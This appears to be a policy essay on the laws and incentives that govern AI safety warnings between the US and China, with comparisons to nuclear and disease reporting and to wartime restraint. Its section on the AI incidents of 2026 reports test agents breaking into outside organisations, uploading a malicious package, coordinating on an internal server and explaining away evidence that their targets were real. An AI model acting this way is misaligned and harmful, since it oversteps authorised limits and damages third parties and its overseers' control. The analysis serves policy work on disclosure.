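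On 24 August 2026 the Treasury suspended this licence indefinitely, along with others covering conference services and education in third countries. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) cites Iran's weapons programmes, attacks on American partners and disruption of energy markets, none of which concerned the universities. The Treasury gave no advance notice, because rules on foreign affairs don't require any, but it gave people until 8 September to wind down existing activities.

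A suspension can greatly disrupt academic work. In its alert *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026), the University of California told staff to submit for review every activity involving Iran or people located there. It warned that individual licences take 3 to 12 months or longer, if the government grants them at all.

Sanctions law already has an exception for another kind of safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft safety* provision allowed the Treasury to license exports to Iran case by case to keep civil aircraft safe. OFAC suspended this policy too on 8 September, according to its *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that OFAC will still consider such requests individually. The policy had never guaranteed anyone a licence, so the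 suspension may have changed little in practice.

The Treasury's list of suspensions does not include the publishing licence, perhaps because publishers had already shown they would go to court over it.

These licences concern Iran. The United States has no general embargo on China, so researchers at unlisted universities in the two countries don't need an academic licence to talk to each other. If Washington imposed an embargo in a crisis, they would depend on whatever licences the Treasury issued.

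### Published work and fundamental research

For contact with China, export controls matter more than sanctions. They have two main exclusions for science.

The first exemption from export controls covers published information. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) explains that technology or software counts as published once anyone can get it and share it without restriction, whether through open libraries, subscriptions or conferences. The exemption also covers manuscripts that authors send to reviewers or conference organisers for possible publication. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

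The other exclusion covers the results of fundamental research. Researchers must intend to publish them, and Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* adds that they must not have accepted limits on publication or on the nationality of the team. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that accepting such limits brings the project under export controls. The exclusion applies only to what the research produces. Controlled technology that researchers need as an input stays under the ordinary rules, according to a note to the Commerce Department's fundamental research rule.

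The exclusion applies even to work with institutions on the Entity List, such as Huawei. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that collaboration limited to fundamental research needs no licence.

Both exclusions suit ordinary science, but they give researchers an incentive to publish dangerous findings. A researcher who plans to publish a method for making AI models hack power stations may be free to discuss it with a Chinese colleague, but she loses that protection if she decides to show it only to that colleague to keep it from criminals.

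### The science agreement and Chinese law

The US-China science and technology agreement does little to protect contact between AI scientists. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and the two governments let it lapse in August 2024, then renewed it for five years that December. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI. It adds protections for researchers' safety and for data sharing. Universities can cooperate without the agreement, but it doesn't exempt them from export controls.

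China's draft export controls of October 2026 exclude published work, as the American rules do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies but exempts those already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese scientist could safely send a published paper abroad but might need permission to send an unpublished test.

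Older Chinese rules are stricter about software flaws. Since 2021, people in China may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. A Chinese scientist who found that an AI model could break into American software would be allowed to tell the software's American maker but not an American colleague. China's counter-espionage law, which Beijing widened in 2023, also covers documents and data related to "national security and interests". That phrase is vague enough that a cautious scientist would say nothing.

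### How NeurIPS banned more than the law did

A foundation in San Diego runs NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences on AI research. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented at the conference, according to The Wire China. On 23 March 2026 the organisers announced in a handbook that they would not accept work from sanctioned institutions, and linked to a broad US government database of them. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected.

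China's scientific bodies reacted within days. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund scholars to attend NeurIPS. It would also stop counting papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its projects. The China Computer Federation joined calls for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists refused to help oversee peer review.

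The organisers reversed the rule the same day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said the database covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals (people and organisations whose assets the Treasury has blocked) and anyone the organisers reasonably believe represents or is affiliated with them. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reports that the list includes about 873 Chinese entities.

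Even the corrected NeurIPS rule may be stricter than the law. It treats peer review, editing and publishing as banned services, but OFAC concluded in a 2004 letter that peer review and copy-editing were allowed, even for an author "with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited". NeurIPS is not clearly wrong, because OFAC was replying to one publisher about four embargoed countries, and separate laws on terrorism may apply to some of the blocked organisations. But the NeurIPS policy places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which suggests that nobody checked it very carefully.

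The damage continued after the mistake was corrected. CAST kept its position, although it said in its statement that Chinese societies could still recognise papers they had evaluated themselves. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect". The boycott was far from complete, however, as people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group are among the organisers of the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026.

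Institutions often forbid more than the law does because they would pay the penalty for a violation, while others lose the benefit of the blocked research. Suppose a conference gains $1,000 from accepting a paper, and its lawyers think there is a 1% chance that accepting it breaks sanctions law. The maximum civil penalty under the statute is $250,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, so the expected penalty is up to $2,500. The conference will reject the paper even though it is 99% sure that accepting it is legal. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact" to be safe.

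### Two researchers and a dangerous result

Suppose an American researcher has built a test of whether AI models can break into the software that runs power stations. A new model does far better on it than anyone expected. She wants to show the test to a colleague at a Chinese university so that he can try it on Chinese models. The table shows how American export controls and, in the last column, wartime law would probably apply.

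| What she sends | If his university is on no American list | If it is on the Entity List | After a declaration of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft paper with the general method and scores, intended for publication | Lawful | Lawful | Needs a licence |
| Private test questions and the prompts that drew out the ability | Depends on the technical content | Usually needs a licence | Needs a licence |
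| Instructions for building the attack | Probably needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

If the Treasury had blocked the university's assets, sanctions law would also apply. The Berman Amendment would protect sending a finished paper, but writing one together could count as a banned service. If any of the material were classified, she could not share it with him.

She could probably take another lawful route and warn engineers at a Chinese power company. Since 2022, the Commerce Department's controls on know-how for hacking tools have excluded vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the people responsible for repairs about a flaw, and information those people need to respond to a cyber incident. Other restrictions might still apply if the company were on the Entity List. The exclusion probably wouldn't cover her academic colleague, because he isn't responsible for repairs.

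A declaration of war would restrict contact much more. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, nobody may send a letter, plan or message from the United States to anyone living in enemy territory unless an official has approved it. The act's version of the Berman Amendment limits only the president's emergency powers, not this ban. A researcher could apply for a licence, but an official would have to read her message before she sent it.

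Congress has not declared war since 1942. In an undeclared war the president would probably use the 1977 act instead, and the Berman Amendment would still apply. Scientists would therefore keep more legal freedom than in a declared war, even if the fighting were just as severe. The government could still classify their work, and the president could confiscate the property of foreigners who had taken part in the hostilities or helped with them.

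### Drafting a safety carve-out

A carve-out for AI safety would have to cover the private exchanges that current law leaves out. It could contain these elements:

| Element | Draft rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Congress puts covered exchanges beyond the reach of sanctions and export controls | The Treasury suspended academic exchange with Iran in a day |
| Subjects | How an AI system failed, how to detect and stop it, and how to test for the fault | Current exceptions depend on publication, not on safety |
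| Exclusions | Model weights, working attacks, weapons instructions, and methods for making models more capable | Leakage |
| Unfinished work | Joint drafting and confidential exchange count as covered | OFAC's view that the Berman Amendment protects only finished works |
| Recipients | Registered safety institutes and emergency offices, plus any victim of an incident, even one on a sanctions list | Sanctions could block a warning to a listed company |
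| Records | The sender files a copy within three days but needs no prior approval | Licences take months |
| Good faith | No penalty for a sender who reasonably believed the exchange was covered | Over-compliance |
| War | A standing licence lets the emergency office send warnings to the enemy | The wartime ban on communication |

The good-faith rule has a precedent in the 1977 sanctions act, which already protects people who rely in good faith on the rules issued under it. The good-faith rule would probably do more than any other element to change what universities and conferences allow.

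The risk of leakage is the hardest objection to answer because, as Bucknall and colleagues warned, sharing a test can spread the ability it measures. Experts would disagree about many cases, and no court can recover information after the recipient has read it. Congress could reduce the risk by first protecting incident warnings and instructions for stopping an escaped agent. Tests would still need a licence, but officials would have to decide on each licence application within days.

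Abuse is easier to detect than to prevent. A company could describe ordinary product research as safety work, and an intelligence service could register a front as a safety institute. The filed copies would help investigators afterwards, but Chinese scientists may refuse to take part if they know that the US government receives a copy of everything. The sender's university could instead keep the copies and release them only under a court order. This would alarm the Chinese government less but slow enforcement.

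A list of permitted exchanges could also make cautious lawyers assume that anything not on it is forbidden. The law would need to state that it does not narrow the Berman Amendment or the exclusions for published work and fundamental research.

Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon because many members distrust talks with China. In the meantime, the Treasury and the Commerce Department could publish joint guidance with worked examples, which would have prevented NeurIPS's mistake. Guidance is easy to withdraw, but it would reduce the number of lawful exchanges that institutions forbid.

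American law can protect only the American scientists in an exchange. China would need a matching exception to its rule on undisclosed flaws so that a Chinese scientist could answer a warning with his own findings without breaking Chinese law.

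## Whether states report emergencies when reporting is costly

Even when a scientist is legally free to warn a rival country, the warning still depends on whether the scientist's government wants it sent. A country that reports an accident can lose trade, prestige and secrets, while other countries get much of the benefit. Most governments have promised to report nuclear accidents and dangerous outbreaks of disease, and their record of keeping those promises is the best guide to how a duty to warn about AI would work.

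| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (revised in 2005) |
| Duty | Tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country the accident may affect | Tell the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may become an international emergency |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after assessing the event, with 48 hours to assess urgent reports |
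| Who first decides whether the duty applies | The country that had the accident | The country that has the outbreak |
| Set penalty for silence | None | None |

### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first suspected their own reactor. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television broadcast a short announcement that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

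No general treaty had obliged Moscow to report the Chernobyl accident sooner, and governments wrote one within five months. The United Nations Treaty Series (1986) shows that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway agreed to be bound by it on 26 September, the day it opened for signature, though Czechoslovakia added a reservation. It came into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties.

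The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", along with waste sites, fuel shipments and radioactive power sources on spacecraft. But states must report an accident only if radioactive material crosses, or may cross, a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government dealing with the accident makes that judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it need not report.

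Some countries have reported nuclear emergencies quickly. Japan informed the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, when the tsunami was already world news. In June 2008 Slovenia warned its neighbours within hours of a coolant leak at its Krško plant, although it used a form that labelled the event an exercise.

Russia's record is worse. In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, and no country reported an accident. Olivier Masson, Georg Steinhauser and colleagues gathered about 1,300 measurements from 29 countries and in 2019 traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia's weather service had measured high levels nearby, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at Mayak. Because the amounts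 that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report the release, even if Mayak was the source.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry first said that a liquid-fuelled engine had blown up and that radiation was normal. Two days later Rosatom admitted that the test had involved a radioactive power source. American officials thought the source was part of a nuclear-powered missile.

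On the day of Rosatom's admission, two Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity for the organisation monitoring the nuclear test ban stopped sending data. Two more stopped on 13 August. The operators blamed network problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Two of the stations soon resumed. The timing looks suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone ordered the stations to stop. The episode shows that other countries can do little when a monitor on the reporting country's own territory stops sending data.

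### Disease outbreaks

The first known patients with SARS, a severe lung disease, fell ill in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. Rumours of deaths reached WHO by email on 10 February 2003, and China reported 305 cases the next day. Officials then hid most of Beijing's cases until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists about them in April. SARS killed 774 people worldwide. China had no formal duty to report SARS, because the health regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

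Governments rewrote those regulations in 2005 to cover any event that may become an international emergency, whatever the disease. The new version also allows WHO to act on news reports and rumours. If WHO asks a government to verify a rumour, the government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours.

COVID-19 tested the new rules. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reconstructed the first weeks of the outbreak in a 2021 report. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two internal notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and the notices soon leaked. WHO staff learned of the outbreak the next day from news reports and the commission's website rather than from a formal notification by China. WHO asked for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, later than the rules allow. That same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded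 Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

The delay was far shorter than with SARS, and the leak probably explains much of the difference. The panel also criticised the countries that received the warning, most of which did little in February even though WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January. It recommended that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without the government's approval.

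South Africa faced travel bans after it promptly reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. It told WHO about the variant on 24 November 2021, and Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa the next day. The European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the bans came too late to keep it out of Europe.

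### Trade barriers and late reports

A country that reports an outbreak may get medical help, but its trading partners may close their borders. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) point out that fear of closed borders discourages governments from looking for outbreaks as well as from reporting them. A government that spends little on laboratories may miss an outbreak and can then truthfully say that it has found nothing.

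The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that governments conceal outbreaks because other countries cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once they know. Under the health regulations, countries must justify such restrictions, but nobody punishes those that don't. According to the paper, close to 25% of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 flu pandemic, and about as many did so during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop thinks WHO's emergency declarations may have made this worse, because they drew attention to an outbreak but carried no penalty for ignoring the advice.

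In a later study, Worsnop coded how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She compared two explanations for late reports, that governments lacked the means to find outbreaks or that they found them and kept quiet. She found evidence that unwillingness, not just inability, causes delays. Better laboratories would therefore help, but governments would also need protection from the consequences of reporting. Her data could include only outbreaks that eventually became known, so they probably understate concealment. The two explanations are also hard to separate completely, because a government that doesn't want to know about an outbreak can choose not to find out.

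*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* also gives some evidence about rewards. It uses meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, when incentives changed twice. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, travellers faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported cases. After another large outbreak in 1996, an international scheme began supplying vaccines to countries that reported, and some countries that had not been reporting started to. Other things also changed in those years, but both times reporting moved in the direction you would expect from the incentives.

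### When silence is the worse choice

Whether a state reports an emergency seems to depend most on how likely others are to find out anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 6 units by reporting an accident. If it stays silent and others discover the accident, it loses the same 6 units and another 3 for having hidden it. The expected loss from silence is then 9 units multiplied by the chance of discovery, so reporting is the better choice only if that chance is above two-thirds. If countries that report also get help worth 3 units, the net loss from reporting falls to 3, and reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery passes one-third.

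The idea that states report emergencies when they expect to be found out fits Japan's prompt report on Fukushima in 2011 and China's slow one on SARS, but not Chernobyl, where the fallout was almost certain to reach a foreign detector. The plant's managers had told Moscow that the reactor was intact, and Soviet officials were used to hiding nuclear accidents. A government may fail to report an emergency because its own people hide it, or because it keeps quiet out of habit without considering whether it will be found out.

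Outsiders who discover an emergency also have to identify its source. European scientists knew within days that someone had released ruthenium, but they could only infer where it came from, so Russia could keep denying that it was the source.

Governments report more reliably when staying silent could hurt them. Russia kept notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches after it suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, since an unannounced launch could look like an attack. An AI agent that escaped into a rival's power network could also look like an attack by the country it came from.

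South Africa's report on Omicron is this section's main example of a country reporting an emergency despite likely punishment. Its scientists routinely shared genetic sequences with colleagues abroad, which would have made concealment difficult. It is too early to know whether the flight bans that followed will make other countries slower to report the next emergency.

### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

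In the summer of 2026, four American companies disclosed that their AI models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. These cases show how long it took before anyone knew there was something to report, but they can't show whether a government would warn a rival, because the companies were informing victims and the public.

| Developer | When its models entered real systems | When it learned of this | When it told the public |
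|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July, at Hugging Face | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and said that an AI agent had carried it out, but the company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause five days later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* takes the ten-day figure from a Wall Street Journal report. The gap was nine days by the dates in OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after noticing suspicious activity on its own network.

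Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from failing to notice what had happened, rather than from hiding it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken over an internal software server, a takeover the company later attributed to its agents. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

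OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, and within two days it had found three incidents (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at that point had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Although Anthropic was actively looking and willing to publish, it took about seven months to find its earliest incident.

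Meta was less forthcoming. The Information reported the incident in an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed it on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. But Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief" and vague, and Meta did not name the company its model had hacked, so its delay is hard to measure.

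Google learned of its incidents from Irregular, the company that had run the tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the laboratories in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own findings around the same time, so Anthropic's search may well have led to Google's discovery. Google made sure the three affected companies knew, but *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google did not think public disclosure was required. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

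Much of this information seems to have come out because one victim, Hugging Face, had good monitoring and published what it found. OpenAI's admission followed, and Anthropic began its search two days later. Without Hugging Face's notice, some of these incidents might still be unknown. The companies also differed in their willingness to disclose, much as governments do in Worsnop's study. Once they knew, OpenAI and Anthropic published within days or weeks, while Google did not disclose until a newspaper was involved.

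### How much outsiders can detect

Radioactive material drifts across borders whether or not a government reports it, and its make-up gives clues to its source. An AI agent leaves traces only in the systems it enters or uses, and those traces may not identify its developer. With a log of more than 17,000 actions, Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in hours but could not identify the model behind it.

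Outside defences can also stop an agent without anyone knowing what it was. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic told PyPI what had happened only after Anthropic's own review in July.

Outsiders can see even less when a dangerous event stays inside the developer's network. From May, OpenAI's agents used an internal server as a message board to exchange requests, and later shared passwords and tools for breaking in. No foreign government could have detected this from outside. A foreign government also couldn't tell from outside if a company discovered during testing that a new model deceives its supervisors.

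Independent testers can see some of what happens before release. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. But outside testers are not a complete safeguard, since Irregular's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake for months.

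Journalists can also uncover incidents, as American reporters helped to do at Meta and Google. Chinese reporters would find it much harder to publish such a story about a Chinese laboratory, although the leaked notices from Wuhan show that information can get past the censors. If neither country reported an incident, Washington would therefore have more reason than Beijing to suspect that the other was hiding one.

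### Terms worth writing into an AI protocol

The nuclear record supports a reporting trigger based on observable facts, such as unauthorised entry into a foreign system. The nuclear convention lets the country with the accident judge how serious it is, which gave Russia its excuse in the ruthenium case. A trigger that required "misalignment" would have the same weakness, because a government would have to decide whether a model was misaligned before it sent a warning. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider its model's behaviour misaligned. Anthropic said in July that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure, but by September, after further study, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

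The victim should also be able to start the exchange. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is meant for alerts, but Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. A Chinese power company in the same position would need its government to be able to ask whether an American laboratory recognised the agent. WHO's right to request verification is a good model, with a reply due in perhaps two hours instead of 24. The first reply could be "We are checking", as long as a substantive answer was due by a later deadline, and any false denial would at least be on record.

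A deadline that starts when a company notices an incident is fair to staff, but it doesn't cover incidents that nobody notices. Each government should therefore require its AI companies to keep records of dangerous tests and search them regularly, and to search them again whenever another AI laboratory reports a new kind of escape, as Anthropic did voluntarily. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, just as a health ministry could avoid reporting outbreaks by spending too little on laboratories to detect them.

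Protection from punishment is harder to write into an agreement. China might respond to an American warning by banning the company's models, and Washington might respond to a Chinese one by tightening chip controls. Each government may have good reason to block a faulty model until its developer has repaired it, and neither would believe a promise never to do so. The two governments could agree that such measures must apply only to the affected model, come with written reasons and expire on a fixed date unless renewed. The record of the health regulations suggests that the governments would sometimes break this rule.

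Rewards for reporting are likely to be more dependable. A country that reports could get immediate help tracing the agent, including logs from the other side's networks that it could not easily obtain otherwise. Access to vaccines gave countries a similar reason to report meningitis. The country receiving the report would also gain by helping, because its logs would show the developer where the agent was still running.

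Some monitoring should be outside American and Chinese control. Institutes in Singapore, Switzerland or Brazil could run decoy servers that look like poorly protected companies and record how AI agents break into them. The institutes would then publish technical descriptions of any agent they caught, without needing permission from either government. Decoys would detect agents that roam widely, as one of Anthropic's models did when it scanned about 9,000 targets, but would miss an agent that went straight for one network. If the two countries also agreed to share data from monitors at home, each should be entitled to ask the other for an explanation within a day of any unexplained gap in the data, so that switching off a monitor would attract attention.

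## Whether any arrangement would survive a war between the United States and China

Sceptics argue that no AI safety arrangement would survive a major war, because AI would be a decisive weapon, enemies share nothing about decisive weapons, and every arrangement needs both sides' consent. No two leading AI powers have fought each other, so the evidence has to come from a war in which only one side had the best AI, and from experience with an older weapon that both sides feared and mostly did not use.

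### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir, helped them. The early strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

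Nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. AI helped the United States hit more targets sooner, but it did not decide a war against a much weaker country.

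This is only weak evidence against the claim that AI would be decisive between the United States and China. In a naval war over Taiwan, finding the enemy's ships a few hours sooner might decide which fleet survives. The US government still guards AI closely. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department's new chip rules in November also cover data centres abroad where Chinese users can rent computing power. A wartime government would probably treat AI as decisive whether or not it was.

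The war in Iran did not interrupt American talks with China on AI. Trump and Xi met three times from May to November, all while the fighting went on. ABC News reports that after the September summit both governments said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and that no country should charge tolls on international waterways. China was not fighting anyone and wanted its oil to get through the Strait of Hormuz, so it had little to gain by ending the AI talks. In a war between the United States and China, each country would be using AI to pick targets on the other side.

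### Why armies left poison gas unused in Europe

The second premise is that enemies share nothing about decisive weapons. Enemies have kept to a common limit on poison gas without meetings or inspectors, although this does not refute the premise.

Gas caused nearly 1.3 million military casualties in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their manufacture. The main powers entered the Second World War with stocks of gas or the means to make it. None of them used it on a large scale on European battlefields, although Germany murdered vast numbers of prisoners in gas chambers.

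The Geneva Protocol is the weakest of the usual explanations. Britain and Germany had both ratified it, but so had Italy, which used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. EBSCO's *Geneva Protocol Is Signed* describes the trouble over American ratification, which came only in 1975. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed, even if Germany had not used it first. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* quotes a later note in which Churchill called it "absurd to consider morality on this topic".

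Fear of retaliation fits the record much better. In a radio address in May 1942, Churchill threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. The following year, President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use such weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies", a pledge quoted in War History Online's *Why Wasn’t Poison Gas Used In WWII?* EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of the historian Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, says that enemy use was always going to be the trigger for the Allies to use gas.

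The exceptions also fit this explanation. Italy used gas against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas many times against China, which had almost none, but hardly ever against American troops, who had plenty. Japan's legal position was the same in both cases, so the ability to retaliate looks like the main difference.

Military planning also helps explain why Germany did not use gas in battle. Legro (2000) writes that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began. Early victories with ordinary weapons and a shortage of raw materials then led Germany to give gas less attention, apart from any fear of the Allies. Gas also slows an army that depends on rapid advances. But these reasons cannot fully explain why Germany still held back at the end of the war, when it was losing and had made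 about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun.

Hitler's advisers wrongly told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents like tabun. German restraint therefore rested partly on a mistake, and an honest exchange of information might have weakened it. Cases like this are a problem for proposals that rivals be open about their weapons in wartime.

The enemies also kept quiet about accidents. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas. More than 600 people went to hospital and over 80 of them died, many because their doctors didn't know what had burned them. The Allies hadn't told even their own doctors about the gas, so they were very unlikely to tell Germany. Bari supports the sceptics on the narrow question of sharing information.

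The gas precedent also transfers poorly to AI because both countries already use AI for intelligence and planning, so a complete ban is not available to them. Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas a rule allowing some gas would start arguments over how much and where. The two countries might manage a narrower rule against releasing AI agents that spread by themselves. But retaliation deters only if the victim can identify the attacker, and engineers may need weeks to learn who sent an agent, whereas soldiers know when they have been gassed.

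### How AI differs from earlier subjects of cooperation

AI safety information is harder to censor than a prisoner's letter, where military news could be separated from a greeting, because an explanation of how an AI system fails is often also an explanation of how to defeat it. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not published its findings. Every military should want to know what went wrong. But if Washington told an enemy which outdated records had led to the mistake, the enemy could move missiles to places where the records were equally outdated. The most useful safety lessons of a war are therefore likely to stay secret until it ends.

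The computers themselves are targets. Iranian strikes knocked out Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that some customers' data is gone for good. One motive was to answer military strength with economic pain, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more weight on the centres' use by the American military as well as by businesses.

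This matters for any neutral country that stores safety records or relays warnings. The Emirates' record as a go-between for Russia and Ukraine did not protect the servers on its soil. A relay would be safer if it avoided cloud services that a military also uses and kept offline copies in several countries.

The lines to a relay are also vulnerable. Most data between the two countries crosses the Pacific in undersea cables, some of which land in Taiwan. In February 2023 both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands broke within a week, apparently because Chinese ships cut them, and the islanders had very little internet for almost two months. A war would bring deliberate cuts on a larger scale, so a warning system would need radio or satellite links too.

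Speed is also a problem. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half. If a fault in an AI system were adding wrong targets at that pace, a warning that took two hours would arrive after about 80 more strikes. Feldstein says the time operators have to check each target is already "exceedingly small". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) concludes that analysts must still know when to question the AI system.

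The understanding Bessent brought back from Shenzhen, that humans should take part in major military decisions, would not slow this down much, because someone with a few seconds to approve a target is still taking part. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, but he did not describe how either could check that the other was keeping to it.

### What a treaty could secure

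The third premise is that every arrangement needs the consent of both enemies. Governments could try to give that consent in advance, by treaty, and international law offers them some support. The main statement of the law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011). The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Under its third article, war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, even between the countries fighting. The Commission deliberately stopped short of presuming that all treaties continue. It set out an order of questions instead:

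1. If the treaty has a clause about war, that clause applies.
2. If it has none, lawyers interpret the text by the ordinary rules.
3. If the answer is still unclear, they weigh the treaty's subject and number of parties against the extent, intensity and length of the war.
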